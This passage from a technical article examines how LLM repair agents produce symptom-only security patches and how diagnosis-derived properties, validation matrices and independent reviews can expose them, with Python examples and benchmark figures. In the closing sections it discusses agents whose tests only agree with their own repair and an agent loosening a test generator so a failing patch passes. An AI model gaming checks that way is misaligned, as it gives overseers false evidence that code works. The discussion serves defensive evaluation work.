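| Share of bad patches exposed by other inputs | 43% | 44% |

In both studies, other inputs exposed fewer than half of the bad patches. The close agreement is a coincidence, since one study fuzzed for ten minutes and the other for 12 hours, and the experts applied different criteria. The figure of 29 also depends on Meta's experts having seen every patch that survived fuzzing, which fits the published pass rates. Still, longer fuzzing alone is unlikely to close a gap this large. The experts' explanations support this. Of the 57 symptom-only patches, 20 added a guard at the crash site, nine added one further downstream, and eight masked a bad value. Only three blocked the particular trigger, the kind of patch that varied inputs expose most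 easily.

The sound library libsndfile provides an example that a stricter postcondition would catch. In one of its compressed formats, each block starts with a header of four bytes per channel. The rest of the block must divide evenly into groups of four bytes per channel, because the decoder unpacks a whole group at a time. A stereo file with 20-byte blocks breaks this rule, since the header takes 8 bytes and leaves 12, which is one and a half groups. The decoder then unpacks more samples than it has room for.

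Kumushi's patch returns an error when a file breaks the rule. Codex worked out the same rule while reading the code, but dropped the requirement that the groups come out even after looking at several other functions. Its patch mainly stops writing once the buffer is full, so the library no longer crashes but still decodes a malformed file. Both patches passed the replay, the tests and the variants. A fix property that requires an error for every file with an uneven number of bytes would reject Codex's patch. If Codex had turned the rule into a test when it first stated it, its own patch would have failed that test.

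In another case, the wrong state was easier to check inside the program than in its output. The mruby compiler replaced a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one after setting the destination of a jump, so the jump landed in the middle of the longer instruction. The interpreter misread the bytes there and used an invalid table index, which caused the crash. Kumushi's patch checks the index before using it, but the compiled program still jumps to the wrong place.

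A suitable invariant for this bug is that every jump must land at the start of an instruction. Kumushi's patch would violate this invariant but satisfy a crash-free constraint on the table position. Codex found the cause by writing a small program to list the compiled instructions, which showed the misplaced jump. An agent that has built such a tool has most of what it needs to turn the invariant into a test.

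Some patches that experts call symptom-only may never misbehave. In the XML library libxml2, a parser moved its reading position back by one byte even when it was already at the start of the text. Kumushi's patch limits the move to the space available, and the raters counted this as fixing the cause. Codex's patch checks whether the parser has stopped. The raters counted this as symptom-only because some code path might move the position back before the parser records that it has stopped. The variants had not exposed such a path.

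The classification therefore involves judgement. On average, two raters agreed on 81% of Codex's patches and 86% of Kumushi's. A stricter executable check might not reject all 57 patches, and some may have no failing input.

### Checks built from the diagnosis

Neither AutoPatchBench nor the experiment with Kumushi tested a check derived from a diagnosis. Meta took the expected state from the developers' repair, and Wang and colleagues took their variants from the crashing input. P2Patch comes somewhat closer, because its attacks target the weakness described in the report. The AutoCodeSherpa experiment tested properties derived from a diagnosis, but many of them checked only for an exception.

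*ContraFix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition from program runs but doesn't use it to accept or reject patches. The tool mutates the crashing input to get some variants that still crash and others that reach the same code safely. It records the program's state in both groups and looks for a condition that separates them, much like an infection condition. In one mruby bug, a run with an argument count of 62 was safe and one with 63 crashed. From this and the values around it, ContraFix inferred that the program needed to make sure its stack had enough space before using it. An agent that saw only the crash might instead have rejected calls with many arguments.

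The condition then guides the model that writes the patch. ContraFix accepts the patch if the program builds, the original input and the available crashing variants no longer trigger the vulnerability, and the benchmark's regression tests pass. With GPT-5-mini, 184 of 200 patches on SEC-bench, a collection of real C and C++ vulnerabilities, passed these checks in a typical run.

Two experienced annotators then read all 184 patches, along with 150 from AgenticRepair, the strongest competing tool. They didn't know which tool had produced each patch.

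| | ContraFix, GPT-5-mini | AgenticRepair, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the benchmark's checks | 184 | 150 |
| Correct | 107 (58%) | 47 (31%) |
| Incomplete or specific to the reported input | 44 (24%) | 22 (15%) |
| Broke valid behaviour | 33 (18%) | 81 (54%) |

Seventy-seven of ContraFix's patches were wrong even though they stopped every available crash variant. The two groups of wrong patches need different checks.

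One of the incomplete patches was for GPAC, multimedia software that keeps a table of the samples in a video file. The patch verifies the table before one function adds an entry, but at least two other functions change the same table without verifying it. Mutated versions of the reported file may never reach those functions. Asserting ContraFix's condition in the repaired function wouldn't reveal the omission either, because the condition now holds there. A useful check would apply the condition to the table itself and generate inputs that reach every function that changes it. This requires a diagnosis that identifies the rule the data must satisfy, not just the function where it failed.

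One of the patches that broke valid behaviour was a repair to OpenJPEG, which reads image files. In one image format, the width, height and maximum brightness can be on one line or spread over several. The malicious file didn't have the usual three values on one line, so ContraFix's patch rejects every file that doesn't. This stops the crash but also rejects valid files. The preservation property would catch the mistake if its generator sometimes put the values on separate lines. A stricter requirement for malicious files wouldn't catch it, because the patch treats those files correctly.

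The comparison with AgenticRepair doesn't show how much ContraFix's condition contributed to correctness, because the tools differ in many other ways. In a separate experiment, the analysis that produces the condition raised the share of bugs with a passing patch from 48.0% to 74.8%. But the annotators examined only patches from the complete tool, so many of the additional patches may be wrong.

*EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns its diagnosis into an acceptance check. Separate agents trace how an attacker's input reaches the vulnerable operation, write a program that reproduces the problem, and work out which inputs the repaired program must block and which it must still accept. Another agent looks for contradictions in their findings and can send the agents back for more evidence.

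EviRepair converts the result into a *validation matrix*, a list of cases with the expected outcome for each. For plexus-utils, one might look like this:

| Archive entry | Expected result | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `../escape.txt` | blocked | the reported attack |
| `../target_EVIL/f` | blocked | a variant of the attack |
| `docs/readme.txt` | written as before | behaviour to preserve |

The first two rows test the fix property and the last tests the preservation property. However, the matrix tests individual cases rather than running a property on generated inputs, so it protects only against variants the agents thought of. A separate reviewer sees the diagnosis, the patch and the matrix results, but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote the patch. The reviewer can reject a patch that passes every case if it doesn't address the root cause.

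The agent that checks the diagnosis has instructions to look for tests that can't detect a bad patch. One example is a test that runs a copy of the vulnerable code, which gives the same result whatever the patch does. Another is a script that prints "PASS" when it reproduces the vulnerability, because a later agent could easily take "PASS" to mean that the repair works.

Shi and colleagues tested variants of EviRepair with the model GLM-5.2 on PatchEval, a set of 230 vulnerabilities in Go, Python and JavaScript programs. A vulnerability counted as solved if the patch passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

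| Diagnosis | Writing and reviewing the patch | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents | Several agents | 73.0% |
| One agent | Several agents | 69.1% |
| Several agents | One agent | 67.8% |
| One agent for the whole task | One agent for the whole task | 60.9% |

The complete system solved 28 more vulnerabilities than one agent working alone, but this doesn't measure the effect of the matrix. No variant removes only the matrix, so the gain could come from dividing the work, checking the evidence or having a second agent review the patch. The single agent was probably OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, because their results are identical in all three languages. Codex with the same model solved 67.4%, so the system's advantage over a good ordinary agent is about half as large.

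EviRepair did best where the repair had to distinguish exactly between permitted and forbidden behaviour, such as which users may perform an action. It had no advantage on flaws that let an attacker make a server send network requests. Shi and colleagues suggest this is because the test environment had no network access, so the agents couldn't observe the forbidden requests and had only a weak check for them. EviRepair also solved none of the few vulnerabilities whose official repair changed four or more files, perhaps because its diagnosis centres on a single root cause.

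Hidden tests can also accept a symptom-only repair, and Shi and colleagues did not have experts examine the patches that passed. EviRepair solved between 90.0% and 95.5% of SEC-bench's 200 catalogued vulnerabilities, depending on the model. ContraFix passed the same benchmark's checks at a similar rate, but the annotators judged little more than half of its passing patches correct. EviRepair's patches may be better, since they also had to pass the matrix and the review, but we can't tell from the pass rate. A direct test would be to run the matrix on patches that experts have already classified and count how many symptom-only repairs it rejects.

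## When the property itself is wrong

A property can contain mistakes of its own, and an agent that trusts a faulty one will accept a bad repair or keep changing a good one. A short function is enough to show how this happens. It should compute the average speed over a list of trips, but it rounds the duration of each trip down to whole hours:

```python
def average_speed(trips):                          # km per hour
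    km = sum(t.km for t in trips)
    hours = sum(t.minutes // 60 for t in trips)    # fault: drops part hours
    return km / hours
```

A user reports that the function crashes for a single trip of 5 km in 20 minutes. `20 // 60` is 0, so the last line divides by zero.

### A diagnosis that fits the failure but is wrong

Suppose an agent concludes that the function can't handle a list with only one trip. It makes "one trip" the bug condition and models the generator on the report, so every trip takes less than an hour:

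```python
trip = st.builds(Trip, km=st.integers(1, 100), minutes=st.integers(1, 59))

@given(trip)
def test_single_trip(t):
    assert abs(average_speed([t]) - 60 * t.km / t.minutes) < 1e-9
```

On the unrepaired program, this test fails exactly as the agent predicted, with a `ZeroDivisionError` on the last line. A reversed test, which requires that exception for every generated trip, passes. The agent then adds a special case at the top of the function:

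```python
    if len(trips) == 1:
        return 60 * trips[0].km / trips[0].minutes
```

This patch returns the right speed for any list containing a single trip, so it passes the fix property however many inputs Hypothesis tries. But the program still crashes on two trips of 20 minutes, and a preservation test for longer lists would even require that crash. Whenever the bug condition is too narrow, preservation tests can require the buggy behavior it leaves out.

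The test failed as predicted because two conditions always occurred together in its inputs. Each list contained one trip, and each trip was shorter than an hour. Varying them separately shows which one matters:

| | Each trip takes 20 minutes | Each trip takes 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One trip | crash | correct speed |
| Two trips | crash | correct speed |

The crash depends on the duration, not the number of trips. The program counts a single 90-minute trip as one hour and, without crashing, returns a speed that is 1.5 times too high. The real bug condition is therefore that at least one trip doesn't take a whole number of hours.

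A programmer can also experiment on the program's state. If she pauses the failing run just before the division and changes `hours` from 0 to 1/3, the function returns the correct 15 km/h, even though the list still has only one trip. So the wrong value of `hours` leads to the failure, and the length of the list doesn't.

Smytzek and colleagues did no such experiments when compiling the lists of conditions that helped repair agents. Their tool, FORECAST, scores a condition by how well it separates failing runs from passing ones. They illustrate it with a small calculator whose subtraction adds, so `2 - 3` gives 5. The only condition with a perfect score concerned the correct code that reads a multiplication's left operand. FORECAST also listed the call to the subtraction code, with a lower score, but not the faulty line. A passing test, `1 - 0`, runs that line too, and adding zero gives the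 same result as subtracting it. AutoCodeSherpa's condition for the wrong `urlize` function in Django was similar.

It is easy to find a condition that perfectly separates failing runs from passing ones when few runs fail. FORECAST found one for 274 of the 300 issues, but the median issue had just one failing test. For 134 issues (45%), none of the listed conditions was in a file that the developers later changed. Even for these issues, the lists raised the share resolved by 20.7 percentage points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.8 with Qwen3.5, compared with 23.7 and 26.6 for the other issues. Some conditions in unchanged files may still describe the failure accurately, because a wrong value can pass through several files before it causes a failure.

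An agent can treat such a list as a set of leads, reading the code around each condition, following the data to another file and dropping whatever doesn't fit. A property instead passes or fails a patch mechanically, so a diagnosis that raises the repair rate may still be too inaccurate to judge repairs. The finding that lists from unrelated issues did no detectable harm offers little reassurance, since an agent can probably recognise and ignore most of them. Smytzek and colleagues didn't test a list that is related to the bug but misleading, which is the usual form of a mistaken diagnosis.

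Language models often misidentify the cause of a bug even when given the right function. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repair 832 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. They examined 812 of the repairs by hand and found 590 faulty. Of these, 271 changed code that wasn't the cause, although the models had received only the functions the developers had changed. The models answered once, without running any code, so a current coding agent would probably do better.

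### One misunderstanding in both the test and the repair

An agent that writes both the property and the repair may misread the requirement the same way in both. For example, it could take "average speed" to mean the average of the individual trips' speeds. For 60 km in an hour and another 60 km in half an hour, that gives 90 km/h, but the correct answer is 80 km/h, because the trips cover 120 km in an hour and a half.

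Suppose the agent's property requires a speed of 90. The unrepaired program returns 120, so it fails the test, as it should. The agent's repair returns 90 and passes, but a correct repair returns 80 and fails. Generating more trips doesn't expose the mistake, because the test computes every expected speed from the same misreading. The trip in the bug report doesn't expose it either, because a single trip has the same speed under both readings.

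The old program gives correct results for trips that take whole hours, so comparing the repair with it can expose this mistake. For 60 km in one hour and 60 km in two hours, the old program returns 40 km/h and the agent's repair returns 45. A preservation test would fail on this input if its generator deliberately produces whole hours.

Cai and colleagues looked for this kind of agreement. In one experiment, they gave each model the faulty functions and the developers' failing tests, and the model wrote a repair and then additional tests for the same bug. They ran each new test on the faulty program, the developers' repaired version and the model's own repaired version. The share of tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' version was 30.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 48.4% for GPT-5. Two annotators then examined a sample of 269 tests and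 found faults in 185.

| What was wrong with the test | Tests |
|---|---|
| It didn't compile | 65 |
| It left out an input or setting needed to trigger the bug | 46 |
| It never reached the faulty code | 7 |
| Its assertion was too weak to notice the bug | 3 |
| It expected a wrong result or exception | 34 |
| It failed for a reason unrelated to the bug | 8 |
| It agreed only with the model's own repair | 9 |
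| It covered only part of the bug | 13 |

Running the tests on the faulty program would have exposed the 121 tests in the first four groups, because they either don't compile or pass when they should fail. An agent that can run code should therefore discard them. The annotators at first agreed only moderately on how to classify the faults (Cohen's kappa of 0.49), so the smaller counts are approximate.

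The nine tests that passed only with the model's own patch are harder to notice. They failed on the faulty program and with the developers' patch. The 13 partial tests passed with the developers' patch, but also with a model patch that failed the developers' own tests. An agent that has only the faulty program and its own patch would count all 22 as successes. At most 84 sound tests in the sample could also have failed before the model's patch and passed after it, so at least a fifth of the tests with that result were misleading.

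Even when repairs passed the developers' tests, 45.7% to 67.7% of the tests accompanying them were invalid, depending on the model. Having a different model write the property removes only part of the risk, because two models can misread the same sentence.

### Properties that check too little

A weak property can fail on the unrepaired program for the right reason and still accept almost any repair. If the test for `average_speed` required only that the speed isn't negative, it would fail at first because of the crash, but a patch that returns 0 whenever `hours` is 0 would pass. The old program doesn't reveal this weakness, so finding it requires trying the property on repairs known to be wrong.

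A vacuous property never reaches its assertion at all. In the following test, the author wanted trips of less than an hour but confused hours with minutes:

```python
@given(st.lists(trip, min_size=1))
def test_short_trips(trips):
    if all(t.minutes < 1 for t in trips):          # meant: under an hour
        expected = 60 * sum(t.km for t in trips) / sum(t.minutes for t in trips)
        assert abs(average_speed(trips) - expected) < 1e-9
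```

The generator draws durations from 1 to 59 minutes, so the `if` condition is never true. Hypothesis counts a run that ends without an error as a pass, so all 100 inputs pass. With `assume` in place of `if`, Hypothesis would have reported an error.

This test passes on the unrepaired program, which shows that the test is faulty. A test that is vacuous for most of its inputs is harder to spot. Suppose only one of its 100 inputs reaches the assertion. That one input is enough to make the test fail on the unrepaired program, so the test looks sound. But a repair that returns wrong speeds for half of the inputs that can reach the assertion will still pass about half of the time.

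Leaving out the trigger has much the same effect, and it was the most common fault in Cai and colleagues' sample. One of the 46 cases was a bug in an equality method in Mockito, a Java testing library. The developers' repair adds a check for whether the two objects are the same object, so a test for this bug has to compare an object with itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5's test compared only null with null and null with other objects, which the faulty method already handled correctly.

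Cai and colleagues suggest that tests which pass both before and after the developers' repair can still serve as preservation tests, because they exercise behaviour that shouldn't change. Their sample contained 56 such tests.

An agent should run the test to measure whether its inputs reach the faulty code. Cai and colleagues also asked the models to predict which lines a test would execute. Of the 44 least accurate predictions, 39 involved a branch, such as predicting the wrong side of an `if` statement. An agent that judges by reading the code is likely to make the same mistake about its own generator.

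### Properties that allow only one repair

The opposite fault is to require something a correct program doesn't have to do. Two obvious repairs of `average_speed` are to divide the total minutes by 60 before computing the speed, and to return 60 times the distance divided by the total minutes. For 21 km in 42 minutes, the first returns 30.000000000000004 and the second 30.0. A test that computes the expected speed with the second formula and requires exact equality would reject the first repair.

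A small tolerance for rounding solves that problem, but it can't help when a property depends on how the repair works. Lu and colleagues describe two pairs of correct patches that show how differently the same bug can be repaired. The first pair fixes a bug in the database Redis that let a script pass a number in scientific notation to a command that accepts only ordinary whole numbers. One patch changes how the scripting code formats numbers, and the other changes a condition in a separate number-conversion library. Both patches pass a test that runs the script and reads the stored value, but only one passes a test that requires a call to a particular formatting function.

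The patches in the second pair change the same function in Hugo, a program that builds websites. Hugo cut off file paths at a `#` because it treated the rest as a link to a section of the page. One patch replaces the `#` with a safe code before parsing the path, and the other processes each part of the path separately and then reassembles the path. An assertion about the path's value halfway through the function could reject either patch, even though the diagnosis named the right function. Lu and colleagues chose these pairs to show how correct patches vary, but did not measure how often generated tests reject a correct patch.

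Their benchmark, SWEPatchTest, does measure false rejections in general. Its issues come from three existing benchmarks. The earlier averages give a test suite partial credit on each issue, whereas these counts allow no mistake:

| Model that wrote the tests | Reproduced the bug | Rejected every wrong patch | Accepted every correct patch | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 47.7% | 28.6% | 9.2% |
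| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 34.9% | 30.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 32.5% | 31.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 49.4% | 22.9% | 6.0% |

Kimi K3's suites reproduced the bug for only a third of the issues, yet they rejected every wrong patch for nearly half. A suite that fails on every version of the program would also reject every wrong patch, so a high rejection rate alone is not evidence that a suite is good. Claude Opus 5 was the best at reproducing bugs but not the best at judging patches. The differences between the top three models in the last column are not statistically significant.

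If rejecting all wrong patches and accepting all correct ones were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol's suites would do both for about 13.6% of the issues. The actual share can't be much above 9.2%, since a suite that judges every patch correctly will almost always also reproduce the bug. The suites therefore seem to reject wrong patches partly by being so strict that they reject correct ones too. The problem was worst on DeepSWE, a set of long engineering tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 96.8% of the wrong patches but accepted only 34.3% of the correct ones. On SWE-bench Multilingual, they rejected 82.6% and accepted 79.2%.

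The last column sets a stricter standard than someone checking a single patch needs, because one wrong verdict among an average of 133 patches per issue counts as a failure. Lu and colleagues define a correct patch as one that passes the official tests, so a generated test can look too strict when it correctly checks something the issue requires but the official tests omit. To limit this, they used a language model's audit and a manual review to remove issues whose official tests were weak or tied to one implementation.

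There is some evidence that trying tests on many patches is a better way to judge them than checking whether they reproduce the bug. Lu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on examples of test writing. When they selected the examples by how well the tests separated correct patches from wrong ones, the trained model's tests accepted 50.3% of correct patches and rejected 64.4% of wrong ones. When they selected the same amount of data only by whether the tests reproduced the bug, the figures were 44.0% and 59.0%. They didn't test whether the difference was statistically significant.

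### Testing the property before trusting it

A developer rarely has dozens of patches for one bug, but a handful of deliberately chosen versions of the program can reveal most of these faults. Nobody appears to have evaluated the following steps as a complete procedure. For `average_speed`, they start from a broader test, with trips of up to five hours and lists of up to five trips:

```python
from collections import Counter

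trip = st.builds(Trip, km=st.integers(1, 100), minutes=st.integers(1, 300))
reached = Counter()

@given(st.lists(trip, min_size=1, max_size=5))
def test_speed(trips):
    speed = average_speed(trips)
    expected = 60 * sum(t.km for t in trips) / sum(t.minutes for t in trips)
    reached["all"] += 1
    reached["all trips under an hour"] += all(t.minutes < 60 for t in trips)
    reached["several trips"] += len(trips) > 1
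    assert abs(speed - expected) < 1e-9
```

**It helps to count the inputs that reach the assertion.** The counter above also records how many lists contain only short trips and how many contain several, because a total of 100 inputs could all be long trips. If almost no lists contain only short trips, such lists need their own generator. The count is most useful on a repaired version, since the old program crashes on some inputs before reaching the counter. It is worth repeating for each candidate patch, in case the patch produces errors that the test discards.

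**Write some symptom-only repairs and confirm that they fail.** Three candidates for this crash follow, along with two correct repairs for the next step:

```python
# Symptom-only repairs: the test must fail on each
if hours == 0: return 0                        # skip the division
hours = max(hours, 1)                          # substitute a valid value
if len(trips) == 1: return 60 * km / trips[0].minutes    # reported case only

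# Correct repairs: the test must pass on both
hours = sum(t.minutes for t in trips) / 60
return 60 * km / sum(t.minutes for t in trips)
```

Each line goes into its own copy of the function. The first bad repair returns 0 km/h for the reported trip and the second returns 5 km/h, so both would pass a test that checks only for crashes or negative speeds. The third would pass the agent's original test, which uses single short trips. If any of them passes `test_speed`, either the expected result is too weak or the generator doesn't produce the inputs that expose the bad repair.

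**A property should pass on two different correct repairs.** The repairs should differ in method or location, like the two Redis patches, because two versions of the same idea will satisfy the same excessive requirement. They don't have to be good enough to ship, so a slow but simple implementation will do, as will candidate patches from two different agents. If one fails, the shrunken input shows which behavior the property rejects. That repair may be wrong, so the failure alone isn't a reason to loosen the property.

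**Someone else should review the property or write a second one.** The earlier steps depend on a judgement about which repairs are correct. An agent that misunderstands average speed would put its own wrong repair in the correct group, and the property would pass every earlier step. The reviewer should therefore see the bug report and the documentation, but not the patch or the first author's reasoning. Writing a second property is more work, but running both on the same patches produces inputs on which they disagree, and someone can then look up the right answer for those inputs. Cai and colleagues also recommend checking every generated test independently before using it as evidence for a patch, but they didn't measure how many mistakes such a review would find.

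**Each later change to the property needs a recorded reason.** It is safest to save the first version before anyone writes the real repair. If the property then fails on a patch, someone may be tempted to edit it, and some edits are justified. If the test had required exact equality and failed because 30.000000000000004 isn't 30, the record could name the failing input, give rounding as the reason and note the new tolerance. An agent could also make a failing patch pass by limiting the generator to trips of whole hours, but it would have no valid reason to record, because the function has to handle short trips. After any change, the property should still fail on the old program and all three symptom-only repairs, and still pass on both correct repairs. With the restricted generator, the property would pass on the old program, which computes whole hours correctly.
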